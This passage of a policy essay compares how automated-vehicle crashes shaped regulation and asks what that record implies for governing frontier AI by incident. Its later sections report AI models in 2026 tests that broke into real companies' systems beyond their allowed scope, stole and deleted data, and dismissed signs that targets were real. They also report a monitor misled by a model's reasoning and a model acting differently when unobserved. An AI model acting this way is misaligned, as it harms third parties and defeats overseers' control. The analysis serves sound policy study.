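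Only the last interval for ISO 21448 looks short. ISO normally reviews a standard after five years, and it decided to revise this one after just over three, which was two years after the Cruise crash. But it had published ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO/TS 5083 in the meantime, and a committee would want to align an overlapping standard with them.

UN Regulation 157 allows a closer comparison, because the United Nations lists the date of every notice about its amendments. One is dated October 6, 2023, four days after the Cruise crash, which could not have influenced it. Between the first notice, in October 2021, and that one, 707 days passed, with notices going out on three dates in between. From then until January 2026, 836 days passed, with notices on two dates in between. The average gaps are

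- before the crash, 707 ÷ 4 ≈ 177 days;
- after the crash, 836 ÷ 3 ≈ 279 days.

The gaps between dates grew longer after the crash. There are 35 ways to choose which three of the seven gaps come after the crash, and only two give a slowdown at least this marked when the gaps are ranked by length. The probability of such a result at random is therefore 2/35, or about 6 percent. However, on each of the three later dates the United Nations issued two notices instead of one. Counting notices instead of dates gives one every 139 days after the crash (836 ÷ 6), which is faster than before. With so few observations, a reasonable change in the counting method reverses the result.

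Two comparable intervals from before a crash and two from after would provide little evidence that the crash sped up the work, even if both later intervals were shorter than both earlier ones. That pattern would occur by chance one time in six, and it could also have other causes, such as committees working faster with practice.

### Rules that carmakers wanted

The best argument that the standards were coming anyway is that carmakers needed some of them to sell their products. Under type approval, a company can't sell a car with a feature that the regulations don't allow. Germany's 2015 proposal was meant to allow automated steering above 10 km/h. A crash gives governments a reason to restrict a technology, so it seems more likely to delay a rule permitting the technology than to speed it up.

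Officials have explained the ADS regulation in the same way. In Xinhua's *UN official hails 1st global driverless vehicle rules, praises China's role* (2026), François Guichard, the secretary of GRVA, said that it creates a framework "to legally enable fully autonomous vehicles" and replaces fragmented national rules. CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that manufacturers feared other countries would block vehicles developed for one market. In The Star's *UN* (2024), Guichard had said it was normal in motoring to settle the rules before a technology arrives, citing electric cars as an example.

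Delegates' accounts leave out the crashes too. When GRVA approved the draft in January 2026, Canada's delegate traced the work back a decade, to the groups on automated driving and automated steering. In the June 2018 debate on creating GRVA, the chair of one of those groups urged a quick decision because automation was a "growing topic of importance for governments, industry and society at large". He may have had Tempe in mind, but the minutes attribute the decision to the request from February. Government delegates have less reason than developers' employees to worry about lawsuits, so their silence about the crashes is slightly stronger evidence. It is still weak, because minutes this brief mostly record positions and decisions, and none of these officials said that the crashes made no difference.

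### What publication dates can hide

A crash can change who joins a committee, what companies pay for and which draft the committee adopts, even if the standard would have come out on the same day without the crash. Committees depend largely on employers lending their engineers, and a company that has just had a fatal crash has more reason to lend them.

Uber again provides the best evidence. In 2020, Kevin Gay of Uber's self-driving unit was secretary of the group writing IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2020). By January 2023, after Uber had sold the unit, Gay was the group's chair (IEEE, 2023). But the other two officers in 2020 came from Intel and Waymo, neither of which had to answer for a fatal crash. Any large developer might have wanted a say in the standard, so the crash can explain only part of Uber's interest.

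The IEEE group would almost certainly have included a crossing pedestrian in its first four scenarios whether or not one had recently died, because this is a common danger for an automated car. The scenario does bear some resemblance to what went wrong in Tempe. The group listed assumptions about the pedestrian's speed, direction and change of direction, and Uber's software had failed to track movements like these.

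UN Regulation 157 shows that a committee can narrow a standard's scope without moving its publication date, so the adoption date alone would not reveal the change. In January 2019 the expert group was working on a general draft for automated lane keeping, but by April it had turned to a version for low speeds (dated list of papers in GlobalAutoRegs, *UN Regulation No. 157*). The text that went to WP.29 a year later allowed automated lane keeping only up to 60 km/h (GlobalAutoRegs, *ALKS*, 2020). WP.29 raised the limit to 130 km/h and added lane changes in June 2022 (GlobalAutoRegs, *UN R157*, 2022).

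The deadline is a more likely reason for limiting the system to slow traffic than the recent deaths are. In June 2019, two industry associations submitted a paper titled "How to secure delivery of ALKS new UN Regulation?" A system for slow traffic is easier to specify because the car needs less distance to stop. The deaths could also have made delegates more cautious about speed, since the Tesla in Mountain View had hit the barrier at about 71 mph (114 km/h).

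## Do repeated minor incidents move rule-makers more than one severe crash?

Emergency crews' complaints about stalled robotaxis led to more changes in California's rules than a Cruise robotaxi's dragging of a pedestrian did. A single severe crash can bring a faster response, as one did in China in 2025, but the speed depends heavily on the regulator's existing powers.

Severe crashes of automated vehicles are rare. Companies reported 927 crashes to NHTSA in the year to June 2026, according to the California State Assembly. Since 2021 they have reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two deaths. Many other failures, such as a car stopping in front of a fire station, involve no crash.

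These incidents have minor outcomes, but some create serious danger. When a robotaxi holds up an ambulance for two minutes, the delay may make no difference to the patient or may be fatal. A robotaxi that drives past a stopped school bus usually does no harm because no child happens to be crossing.

### From blocked streets to a state law

In January 2023, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority asked the CPUC to reject Waymo's request to run a citywide commercial service. Its letter described 911 calls about robotaxis that had stopped in traffic lanes, some for minutes and others for hours. The authority thought the calls captured only a fraction of the stops, because most reports came from late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911. The reported failures were concentrated downtown, on transit and bicycle routes, and on the 12 percent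 of streets where more than 68 percent of the city's severe and fatal crashes happen.

The letter didn't stop robotaxis from expanding. In August 2023, the CPUC allowed Cruise to carry paying passengers around the clock, and more blocked streets followed within days. But in 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777, which requires companies to

- keep a dedicated telephone line for emergency responders;
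- give remote operators the ability to immobilize a vehicle;
- let emergency officials move a vehicle or have it moved;
- fit certain vehicles with a two-way voice link.

The law also lets emergency officials tell companies to keep their vehicles out of an area, and lets police issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule.

In 2026, legislative staff attributed the law to concerns raised by public safety officials in San Francisco. They were writing two years after it passed, but its contents support their account, since nearly every provision deals with a problem that firefighters or police would have at the scene. The dragging in October 2023 may have helped the bill by making legislators more willing to act against robotaxi companies, but it is a plausible source for only one provision, the remote operator's ability to immobilize a car. That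 ability would be just as useful to a fire crew whose hoses a robotaxi was about to drive over.

### How the emergency rules work

The DMV implemented the law in regulations it adopted on April 28, 2026. Since July 1, companies have had to keep staff ready to answer the emergency line within 30 seconds whenever one of their driverless cars is on a public road. The person who answers must know what the car is doing. Someone standing beside the car must be able to reach staff just as quickly through the voice link.

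In larger emergencies, local officials can send companies an electronic message that closes an area to automated vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that a company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave, and no more of its vehicles may enter until the incident is over. The DMV can restrict or suspend the permit of a company whose vehicles violate the closure.

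Both time limits apply to the company's response, not the car's movement. A company could answer a firefighter in ten seconds and still need 20 minutes to get a stalled car out of the way. A car that has stopped because its software cannot determine what to do may also be unable to drive away when ordered to. The law also lets officials move the car themselves, which is an important backup in these cases, though it takes a responder away from the emergency.

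The notices of noncompliance have limited force. An officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers, and the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer marked the driving as dangerous. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so officials may never learn of a notice the company fails to hand over. The rules specify no penalty for the violation itself. According to legislative staff, the notices date from January 1, 2026, almost four months before the DMV adopted its regulations.

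A power failure in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, shows why responders wanted a guarantee that their calls would be answered. With traffic signals out, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or longer. Dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and one call was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

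The blackout can't have prompted the requirement for a telephone line, which had been in AB 1777 since 2024, even though the telephone rule took effect about six months after the blackout. But officials were still revising the rule's details in January 2026, and the blackout may have made them less willing to relax those details.

### School buses, construction zones and a warning from NHTSA

Outside California, schools have also complained. The school district in Austin, Texas, used bus cameras to record Waymo cars driving past buses that had stopped for children. NHTSA began investigating how Waymo cars behaved around stopped school buses in October 2025, and the company recalled its software that December. Claims Journal reported that by July 2026, Waymo had also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway trips after its cars drove through construction zones at speed.

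In an open letter to developers of driverless vehicles on July 8, 2026, NHTSA administrator Jonathan Morrison wrote that over several months the agency had found "a clear pattern" of interference with emergency responders (NHTSA, 2026). Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", a term from ISO 21448 for inadequate design or performance. He denied that emergency scenes were rare "edge cases" and told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month to present solutions.

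The letter imposed no new requirement. Morrison mentioned no death or individual crash, so the number of incidents seems to have been enough to get the agency's attention. NHTSA had to learn of some of them through complaints, because its crash-reporting order doesn't require a report when a robotaxi blocks an ambulance without hitting anything.

The order gives NHTSA a steady supply of evidence about crashes. Between June and December 2025, companies reported 517 alleged crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems and 787 of vehicles with Level 2 systems, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). From June 2025 to July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

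### A federal standard for how automated vehicles drive

NHTSA is also planning the first federal performance standard for automated driving (RIN 2127-AM99). It intends to define "behavioral competencies", situations a vehicle must be able to handle, and to write a test for each. Stopping for a school bus with flashing lights would be an obvious candidate. The agency would also choose measurements to predict how safely vehicles will perform and to track how they do on the road.

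The press has presented the rule as a response to Waymo's troubles. Claims Journal's article, by a Bloomberg reporter, describes it as an attempt "to address mishaps", but that is the reporter's explanation. Morrison's reason, given in the interview, is that manufacturers should be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle meets the requirements. NHTSA's formal case is similar. The agency argues that there is no uniform way to assess these vehicles, that companies face a patchwork of state laws, and that a single federal approach would encourage innovation. The government classes the rule as deregulatory.

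The incidents probably didn't start the work behind NHTSA's rulemaking. NHTSA announced the rulemaking on March 10, 2026, 120 days before Morrison's letter, so the letter and the meetings that followed can't have prompted it. The school-bus failures could have, since they began in 2025, but NHTSA had asked how to assess an ADS as early as December 2020. In November 2025 it also held a workshop with separate sessions on performance assessment and emergency responders.

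Repeated minor incidents may still affect what the standard covers. A federal standard needs an objective test, and a failure that keeps happening in the same way is relatively easy to turn into a test. An engineer can park a school bus on a track, switch on its lights and see whether the automated car stops. The crash in which a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian would be much harder to reproduce, because it depended on another car throwing her into the robotaxi's path and on where her body came to rest. A test based on that crash might check only that sequence and miss other ways a person could be trapped under a car.

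Tests of common situations have a weakness too. A company could train its software on the bus and cones used at the track without making it much better at recognizing a different bus in the rain. NHTSA would need to vary the conditions, which would make it harder to give manufacturers the certainty Morrison wants.

The rule was still at an early stage in the fall of 2026. NHTSA planned to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking in October. In early September, Fischer (2026) reported in *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* that the agency was still developing the notice. According to Heavy Duty Trucking, specific requirements were "a long way" from final. Morrison hopes to finish the rule before the president's term ends in January 2029.

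### Removing requirements at the same time

NHTSA has moved faster on removing old requirements than on writing the new standard. In June 2026 it proposed to stop requiring brake pedals in vehicles that only an ADS can drive. Popa (2026) notes in *Trump DOT proposes dropping brake pedal requirement for autonomous vehicles* that these vehicles would still have to stop within the required distance. The change would help Tesla's Cybercab and Amazon's Zoox. Earlier proposals would exempt such vehicles from rules on windshield wipers, defrosters and gear displays. Morrison also sees no need for mirrors in a car that no human will drive.

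Taken alone, these changes are sensible, since a vehicle without a driver doesn't need wipers to clear a driver's view. NHTSA says each would maintain the current level of safety performance. But the old standards never tested how well the driver drove. States tested human drivers through licensing, and there is no federal test yet of how well software drives.

The proposals on brakes and wipers are already formal drafts, but the performance standard hasn't reached that stage. Fischer reports that NHTSA has separately granted its first exemption for commercial robotaxis without steering wheels or pedals. Companies may therefore be selling rides in such vehicles for years before a federal standard sets how well they must drive.

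This sequence suggests that the incidents are only part of the reason for the performance standard. The administration wants far more automated vehicles on the road, and the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) also sought comments on Zoox's application at the March forum where Morrison set out the agency's plans. A federal standard would help developers by reassuring the public and giving companies a single set of tests. Robotaxis that block ambulances threaten the planned expansion, which gives even an administration that favors deregulation a reason to address such incidents.

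### The Xiaomi crash in China

On the night of March 29, 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 electric car hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, killing the three university students inside. According to Xiaomi, the car was using its Level 2 driver assistance at 116 km/h as it approached roadworks that had closed its lane. The system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and began to slow down. The driver took over about a second later, but the car hit the barrier within a few seconds of the warning. Its last confirmed speed was about 97 km/h.

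| Date | Official step | Time from the crash |
|---|---|---|
| February 28, 2025 | The industry ministry and the market regulator publish a notice tightening control of driver assistance, recalls and software updates | 29 days before |
| April 16, 2025 | The ministry meets carmakers and tells them not to exaggerate what their systems can do | 18 days after |
| September 17, 2025 | The ministry publishes a draft mandatory standard for Level 2 systems | 172 days after |
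| September 19, 2025 | The market regulator announces Xiaomi's recall of more than 116,000 SU7s for a software update | 174 days after |

The ministry presented the April meeting as a way to carry out the February notice, which already told carmakers not to mislead customers about driver assistance. The meeting looks like a direct response to the crash, and news reports treated it as one, but the effort had already begun. The crash may well have led officials to enforce the notice sooner and more firmly than they would have otherwise.

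The draft standard is harder to judge. Less than six months is very little time to write a technical standard from nothing, but the drafters could build on the voluntary standards for Level 2 systems that China published in 2024. The draft would require cars to monitor whether drivers are paying attention from January 2027. That requirement doesn't closely address this crash, in which the driver had only a few seconds to react after the warning, and UN Regulation 171 had introduced a similar one the year before. The most likely effect of the deaths is to make it easier to turn voluntary requirements into mandatory ones.

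### Repetition, severity and the power to act

| Case | First official action | New general requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked streets in San Francisco | Voluntary cut in Cruise's fleet, seven months after the January 2023 letter | AB 1777 in 2024, with the telephone rule in force from July 2026 |
| Waymo's school-bus and construction-zone failures | NHTSA investigation of the school-bus failures, opened in October 2025 | Federal performance standard, not yet proposed in September 2026 |
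| Cruise dragging | Suspension of permits after 22 days | Probably some wording in California's 2026 rules |
| Xiaomi crash | Meeting with carmakers after 18 days | Draft mandatory standard after 172 days |

Officials acted within about three weeks of each of the two severe crashes. They took months to act on the blocked streets in San Francisco, but the resulting duties were more detailed. Four cases can't establish a rule, particularly as all four are well known because officials responded. Many other stalled cars, and some deaths, led to no new rules. For example, NHTSA never wrote the driver-monitoring standard that the NTSB requested in H-20-3 after the Mountain View crash.

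One advantage of frequent failures is that they show whether a remedy works. Suppose a certain kind of serious collision happens at random once every 10 million miles. The chance of driving 30 million miles without one is

exp(−30/10) ≈ 5 percent.

A regulator would therefore need about 30 million miles without such a collision to be 95 percent confident that a software update had brought the rate below one per 10 million miles. That is almost half the distance Waymo drove in California between 2023 and September 2025. But if a fleet blocks several fire engines a month, officials can tell within a few months whether an update has helped.

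Large counts can mislead, however. The 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout had one main cause, so they provide much less evidence about Waymo's cars in general than the same number of stops on different days would. Until 2026, the DMV had no systematic count of such stops and learned about them from social media and the news. Companies must now report each stop, how long it lasted, and whether the car was blocking an emergency vehicle.

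Repeated incidents also create persistent complainants. Fire departments, transit agencies and school districts deal with robotaxis every week, keep records and know which state officials to contact. In September 2026, the National Association of City Transportation Officials (NACTO) sent NHTSA a long list of recommendations, summarized in its *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026). The victim of a single crash has no comparable organization, and may settle with the company and never speak publicly about it. This fits Balleisen's finding that a series of crises is more likely to bring significant reform than one crisis.

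A death attracts far more attention than a stalled car, but officials can use that attention only if they have a response ready. The Chinese ministry had issued its notice a month before the Xiaomi crash. It also both approves new car models and drafts the mandatory standards for them, while no American agency has both powers over automated vehicles. The ministry's earlier work and its powers may therefore explain the speed of the Chinese response as much as the three deaths do.

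California offers a fairer comparison, because the same agency dealt with both kinds of incident. The DMV could suspend Cruise's permits as soon as it judged the cars unsafe, so it didn't need a new rule to respond to the dragging. It had no similar remedy for blocked streets, because suspending a permit would have been a drastic penalty for stalling. This may be part of the reason complaints about blocked streets changed more of the rules.

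## What does this record imply for governing frontier AI by incident?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, developed by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In 2026, several frontier models broke into real companies' computer systems during safety tests. Companies, prosecutors and legislators responded within months, so one can check whether AI incidents lead to rules under the same conditions as crashes did.

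Four conditions seemed to help a crash lead to a rule:

- people outside the company could see the harm;
- an independent investigator had access to the data;
- a committee or agency had a draft ready to use;
- an authority could withdraw permission to operate.

Pennsylvania's task force had been working for almost two years when the Uber car crashed, so it could add the lessons to its guidance within four months. California could suspend Cruise's permits quickly because it had issued them. The NTSB investigated the Mountain View crash thoroughly, but NHTSA had no driver-monitoring standard ready to adopt. Regulators may respond faster to a crash if they already have a task force, permitting power or a standard ready to adopt, but with so few cases this is only a hypothesis.

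### The break-ins of 2026

OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were taking a cybersecurity test and were essentially trying to steal the answers, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. About 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to carry out tasks on their own, took part in the attack. According to the broadcaster KQED, OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers.

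*5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its test records two days later. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and on July 30 reported three incidents, about one for every 47,000 runs. It had told its Claude models that they had no internet access, but a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected. One model attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed.

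Other developers had similar cases. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) described Meta's case, and The Indian Express (2026) reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported an incident from its tests of Mythos 5 on August 4. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

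Outsiders could see only some of this harm. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI linked it to its own tests. But Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant records, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, so for about seven months it hadn't known that its model had broken into other organizations' systems. A car crash on a public road usually comes to light the same day, even if the company leaves out the worst part, as Cruise did.

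### Who investigates

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. By September, it had instead concluded that the models tended to disregard evidence that the systems were real and were willing to risk harm to complete their task. Its researchers had rerun parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

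The difference between the July and September accounts matters for any rule that follows. A legislator who read only the July account might require companies to keep tests off the internet. The September account also points to a fault in the model that could cause harm wherever the model has access to something valuable.

Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for an independent investigation. METR can see records from outside the period of the incidents and talk to employees, who may share confidential information. The agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR has much better access than an outsider normally gets, and its investigation is more independent than the review Cruise bought from its law firm. But METR has this access because Anthropic granted it, whereas the NTSB can investigate a crash whether or not the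 company agrees.

In OpenAI's case, the company and a group of outside investigators made the details public. Pennsylvania has since joined a coalition of 15 states demanding transparency from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*), and California's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

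A subpoena can compel a company to hand over documents, but METR can't issue one. However, prosecutors look for violations of law, and a company that expects a lawsuit has reason to say as little as possible. The NTSB largely avoids this problem because it doesn't assign blame. SB 53 creates no comparable investigator for AI.

### What the companies changed

The clearest effects so far are inside the companies. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within the permitted scope. It now runs such a test before releasing a model. This is nearly conclusive evidence of a scope effect, because the test reproduces the circumstances of the incidents and Anthropic cites the incidents as its reason for running it.

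It is harder to tell whether the new models are safe, as it was with Tesla's recall. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 percent of the time. They always stated first that their environment was simulated, which was true, so the result may not predict what they would do in a real one. Anthropic also tested new monitoring software on the old records. One type of monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the targets weren't real.

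Part of OpenAI's response was to ask California in August to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also links the request to the Hugging Face incident. As with Uber's support for UL 4600 after the Tempe crash, the motive may be partly to repair the company's reputation. OpenAI may also want its rivals to bear the same costs.

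### A pledge with deadlines

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a self-regulatory plan built on independent audits and internal controls. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the government and the companies agreed on dates in December. By December 31, each company should form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it aims to convene an independent board committee to review compliance.

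The pledge is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. The internal standards may also turn out weaker than AVSC's best practice on test drivers, which every member had to agree to and anyone can read. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, would be an obvious body to turn the internal standards into a common one.

The timing suggests that the summer's incidents contributed to the pledge, but officials in Washington had begun to change their minds before then. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its cybersecurity capabilities. That announcement got officials' attention without anyone being harmed. If Bullock is right, a demonstration of what a model can do may work as a focusing event, as a disaster can.

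### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act looks like an immediate response to OpenAI's disclosure. Its sponsors introduced it on July 23, two days after the disclosure. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, includes a statement by one sponsor, Erin Houchin, referring to an AI system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". The bill would require the largest developers to publish risk-management frameworks, undergo independent audits and report incidents.

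But the incident can't have started this work. The bill's text, published by Rep. Lori Trahan's office (2026), is time-stamped the morning of July 22, less than two days after the disclosure. It grew out of a much longer draft that Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described on June 4. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* shows that the draft already defined a "critical safety incident" and provided for independent verification organizations. So the incident gave the sponsors an argument for a bill they had already written. It might have hastened the bill's introduction by a few days, but there is no evidence that it did.

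Later changes to the bill are harder to explain. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) noted that the June draft could have overridden three state laws on frontier developers. The July version would have taken precedence over new state laws on audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients. By December, Trahan had a revised version that left stronger state laws in place. The incidents may have made it harder to argue for weakening state protections. But ordinary politics could account for the change, because Bullock and others had been attacking the provisions on state laws since the summer, and Obernolte, the bill's Republican co-author, had not formally joined the new version.

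Two other bills joined it, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares all three. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. That clause closely fits the break-ins, though someone drafting a liability law for AI agents might well have included it even if they hadn't happened.

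The bills also differ in how they treat models before release, which is when the break-ins occurred. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases a model. That requirement alone would not stop an unreleased model from attacking someone during a test, just as UL 4600 did not cover the kind of road testing that killed a woman in Tempe. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before the companies use them internally. Most of that act's measures would take 18 months to start.

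At least one bill has a different stated cause. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would direct CAISI to track how well AI systems can develop their own successors. According to Rep. Whitesides's office, it responds to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for government help in controlling the pace of development.

None of the three major bills was law by early December. Eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Automated-vehicle legislation had got further than that before the Tempe crash but still failed.

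State officials could act sooner because they already had enforcement powers. By November 16, less than four months after OpenAI's disclosure, California's attorney general had sued the company, arguing that its lack of safeguards led to the hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). NHTSA and California's DMV also used existing powers, over defects and permits respectively. But a lawsuit takes longer than suspending a permit, and California issues no permits for testing AI models, so it had none to suspend.

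### What companies have to report

The main reporting laws require companies to act quickly once an incident qualifies, but they mostly define an incident by the harm it has caused. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, sets out California's definition. The New York terms come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and the European terms come from the AI Act and its accompanying code of practice.

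| Law | Who must report | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from tampering with or theft of its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days, or sooner if there is an imminent risk of death or injury |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Critical safety incidents, which also generally involve actual harm | 72 hours |
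| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Serious incidents, such as deaths, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay"; the voluntary code sets limits of 2 to 15 days |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it behaves, so someone who steals them has the model. These state laws and the FRONTIER Act define a catastrophic risk roughly as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

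The OpenAI hack fell outside California's law. At a hearing on August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, said it "did not meet the threshold". Hundreds of agents had attacked another company's servers, but nobody had died or been hurt. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, by contrast, can require a report when an automated vehicle damages another car, even if there are no injuries.

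The June draft in Congress would have set a lower threshold. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it didn't require actual harm, though it left out the state laws' provision on models that deceive their developers. The draft came out seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, so its drafters had identified the gap before an incident exposed it.

Even when a company reports an incident, the public may learn little. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that California exempts the reports from its public-records laws and will publish only an annual summary without names. The summary must also omit trade secrets and anything that would compromise cybersecurity, according to the statute as reproduced by CounselStack. There are good reasons for this, since a detailed account of a break-in could help someone repeat it. But a standards committee would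 find it harder to write a clause from an anonymous summary than from individual crash reports, which NHTSA publishes and outsiders can search for patterns.

SB 53 requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. These summaries could reveal a danger before a model is released, but they cover only risks that the company has assessed, and Anthropic had not anticipated the circumstances of its own incidents.

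### The argument for waiting

Incident-driven governance means making or tightening rules mainly in response to harm that has already happened. The argument for it has five steps:

1. Before a technology fails in practice, nobody can be sure which failures will matter most.
2. Rules written early may therefore address the wrong risks and be difficult to change.
3. Incidents show which risks are real and why the existing safeguards didn't work.
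4. They also give politicians a reason to act.
5. Governments can then make better rules in time to prevent something worse.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI-governance group Fathom, supports the first two steps. "Trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work," he says in a statement reproduced by Capitol Releases. UN Regulation 79, with its checks for hands on the wheel, is a good example of the problem he describes. But he concludes that independent verifiers should assess models, not that governments should wait.

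But early rules sometimes anticipate what will go wrong, and SB 1047 did so better than SB 53, a later and narrower bill by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required companies to report incidents in which a model acted on its own, rather than at a user's request, in a way that raised the risk of severe harm. That might have covered the OpenAI hack, although the company could have disputed the level of risk. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Wiener now says Newsom should have signed SB 1047.

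The third step is the strongest. Anthropic learned something from its incidents that its own testing had not revealed, and wrote a new test as a result. The crashes produced similar lessons, such as the need to review recordings of test drivers. These benefits depend on somebody finding out what happened.

Political will is less dependable. Three state legislators, Wiener in California, Alex Bores in New York and Daniel Didech in Illinois, called the hack "a warning shot to us all" and asked companies for a safety pact (KTVU, *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact*, 2026). In discussions of AI risk, a warning shot is an incident alarming enough to prompt action but mild enough to recover from. The 2016 and 2018 deaths in crashes involving Autopilot were warning shots for partial automation, but the United States still has no standard for driver monitoring.

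### How fast the rules would have to be

The fifth step depends on timing. UL 4600 took 706 days from the first talks about it to publication, which was quick for a document of its kind. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) dates the release of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's most capable public model, to November 9, 2026. The 706 days before that began on December 3, 2024. In that period, Anthropic released at least seven flagship models: Claude Opus 4, 4.1, 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7, followed by Fable 5 and Fable 5.2. The average interval was therefore at most

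706 ÷ 7 ≈ 101 days.

A committee that started work on a standard in December 2024, using evidence from the best model then available, would have published it seven flagship models later. That count is conservative because it leaves out other releases, including the Mythos models.

Lighter documents would do better. AVSC published its best practice on test drivers about seven months after its founding, enough time for roughly two flagship model releases at this pace. A standard can also outlast the models it was based on if it doesn't depend on their design. UL 4600 relies on safety cases, so it didn't need rewriting for every new sensor. Similarly, a requirement to show that a model can't reach outside systems during a test would not date as quickly as a test based on Mythos 5's behavior.

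### Three objections

The best-known objection to governing AI by incident is that the first serious failure may leave no chance to write better rules. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who has long warned of human extinction, argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people will have to align a sufficiently powerful AI correctly on the first critical try. If he is right, the road cases are a poor guide, because the worst automated-vehicle crash kills a few people and a regulator can then ground the fleet, but nobody could recall an AI system that had already escaped human control.

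The 2026 record supports only part of the common argument that companies should have to report near misses because milder failures will come first. Anthropic says the incidents were more severe examples of behavior it had already described in the documents it publishes with new models. In one earlier test, Claude Fable 5 had justified taking part in price-fixing, a practice it had previously called unethical. Despite these warnings, the company's checks before release didn't reveal how serious the problem was in Mythos 5. Near-miss reports can help only if someone has the time and authority to act on them, and they wouldn't help at all if a model's behavior changed too suddenly to produce any near misses.

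Failures could also stay hidden. Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well while weak and stops once it is strong enough to succeed. A government that waited for incidents would then see none until it was too late. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. But Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers, which is a reason to be cautious about models' self-reports.

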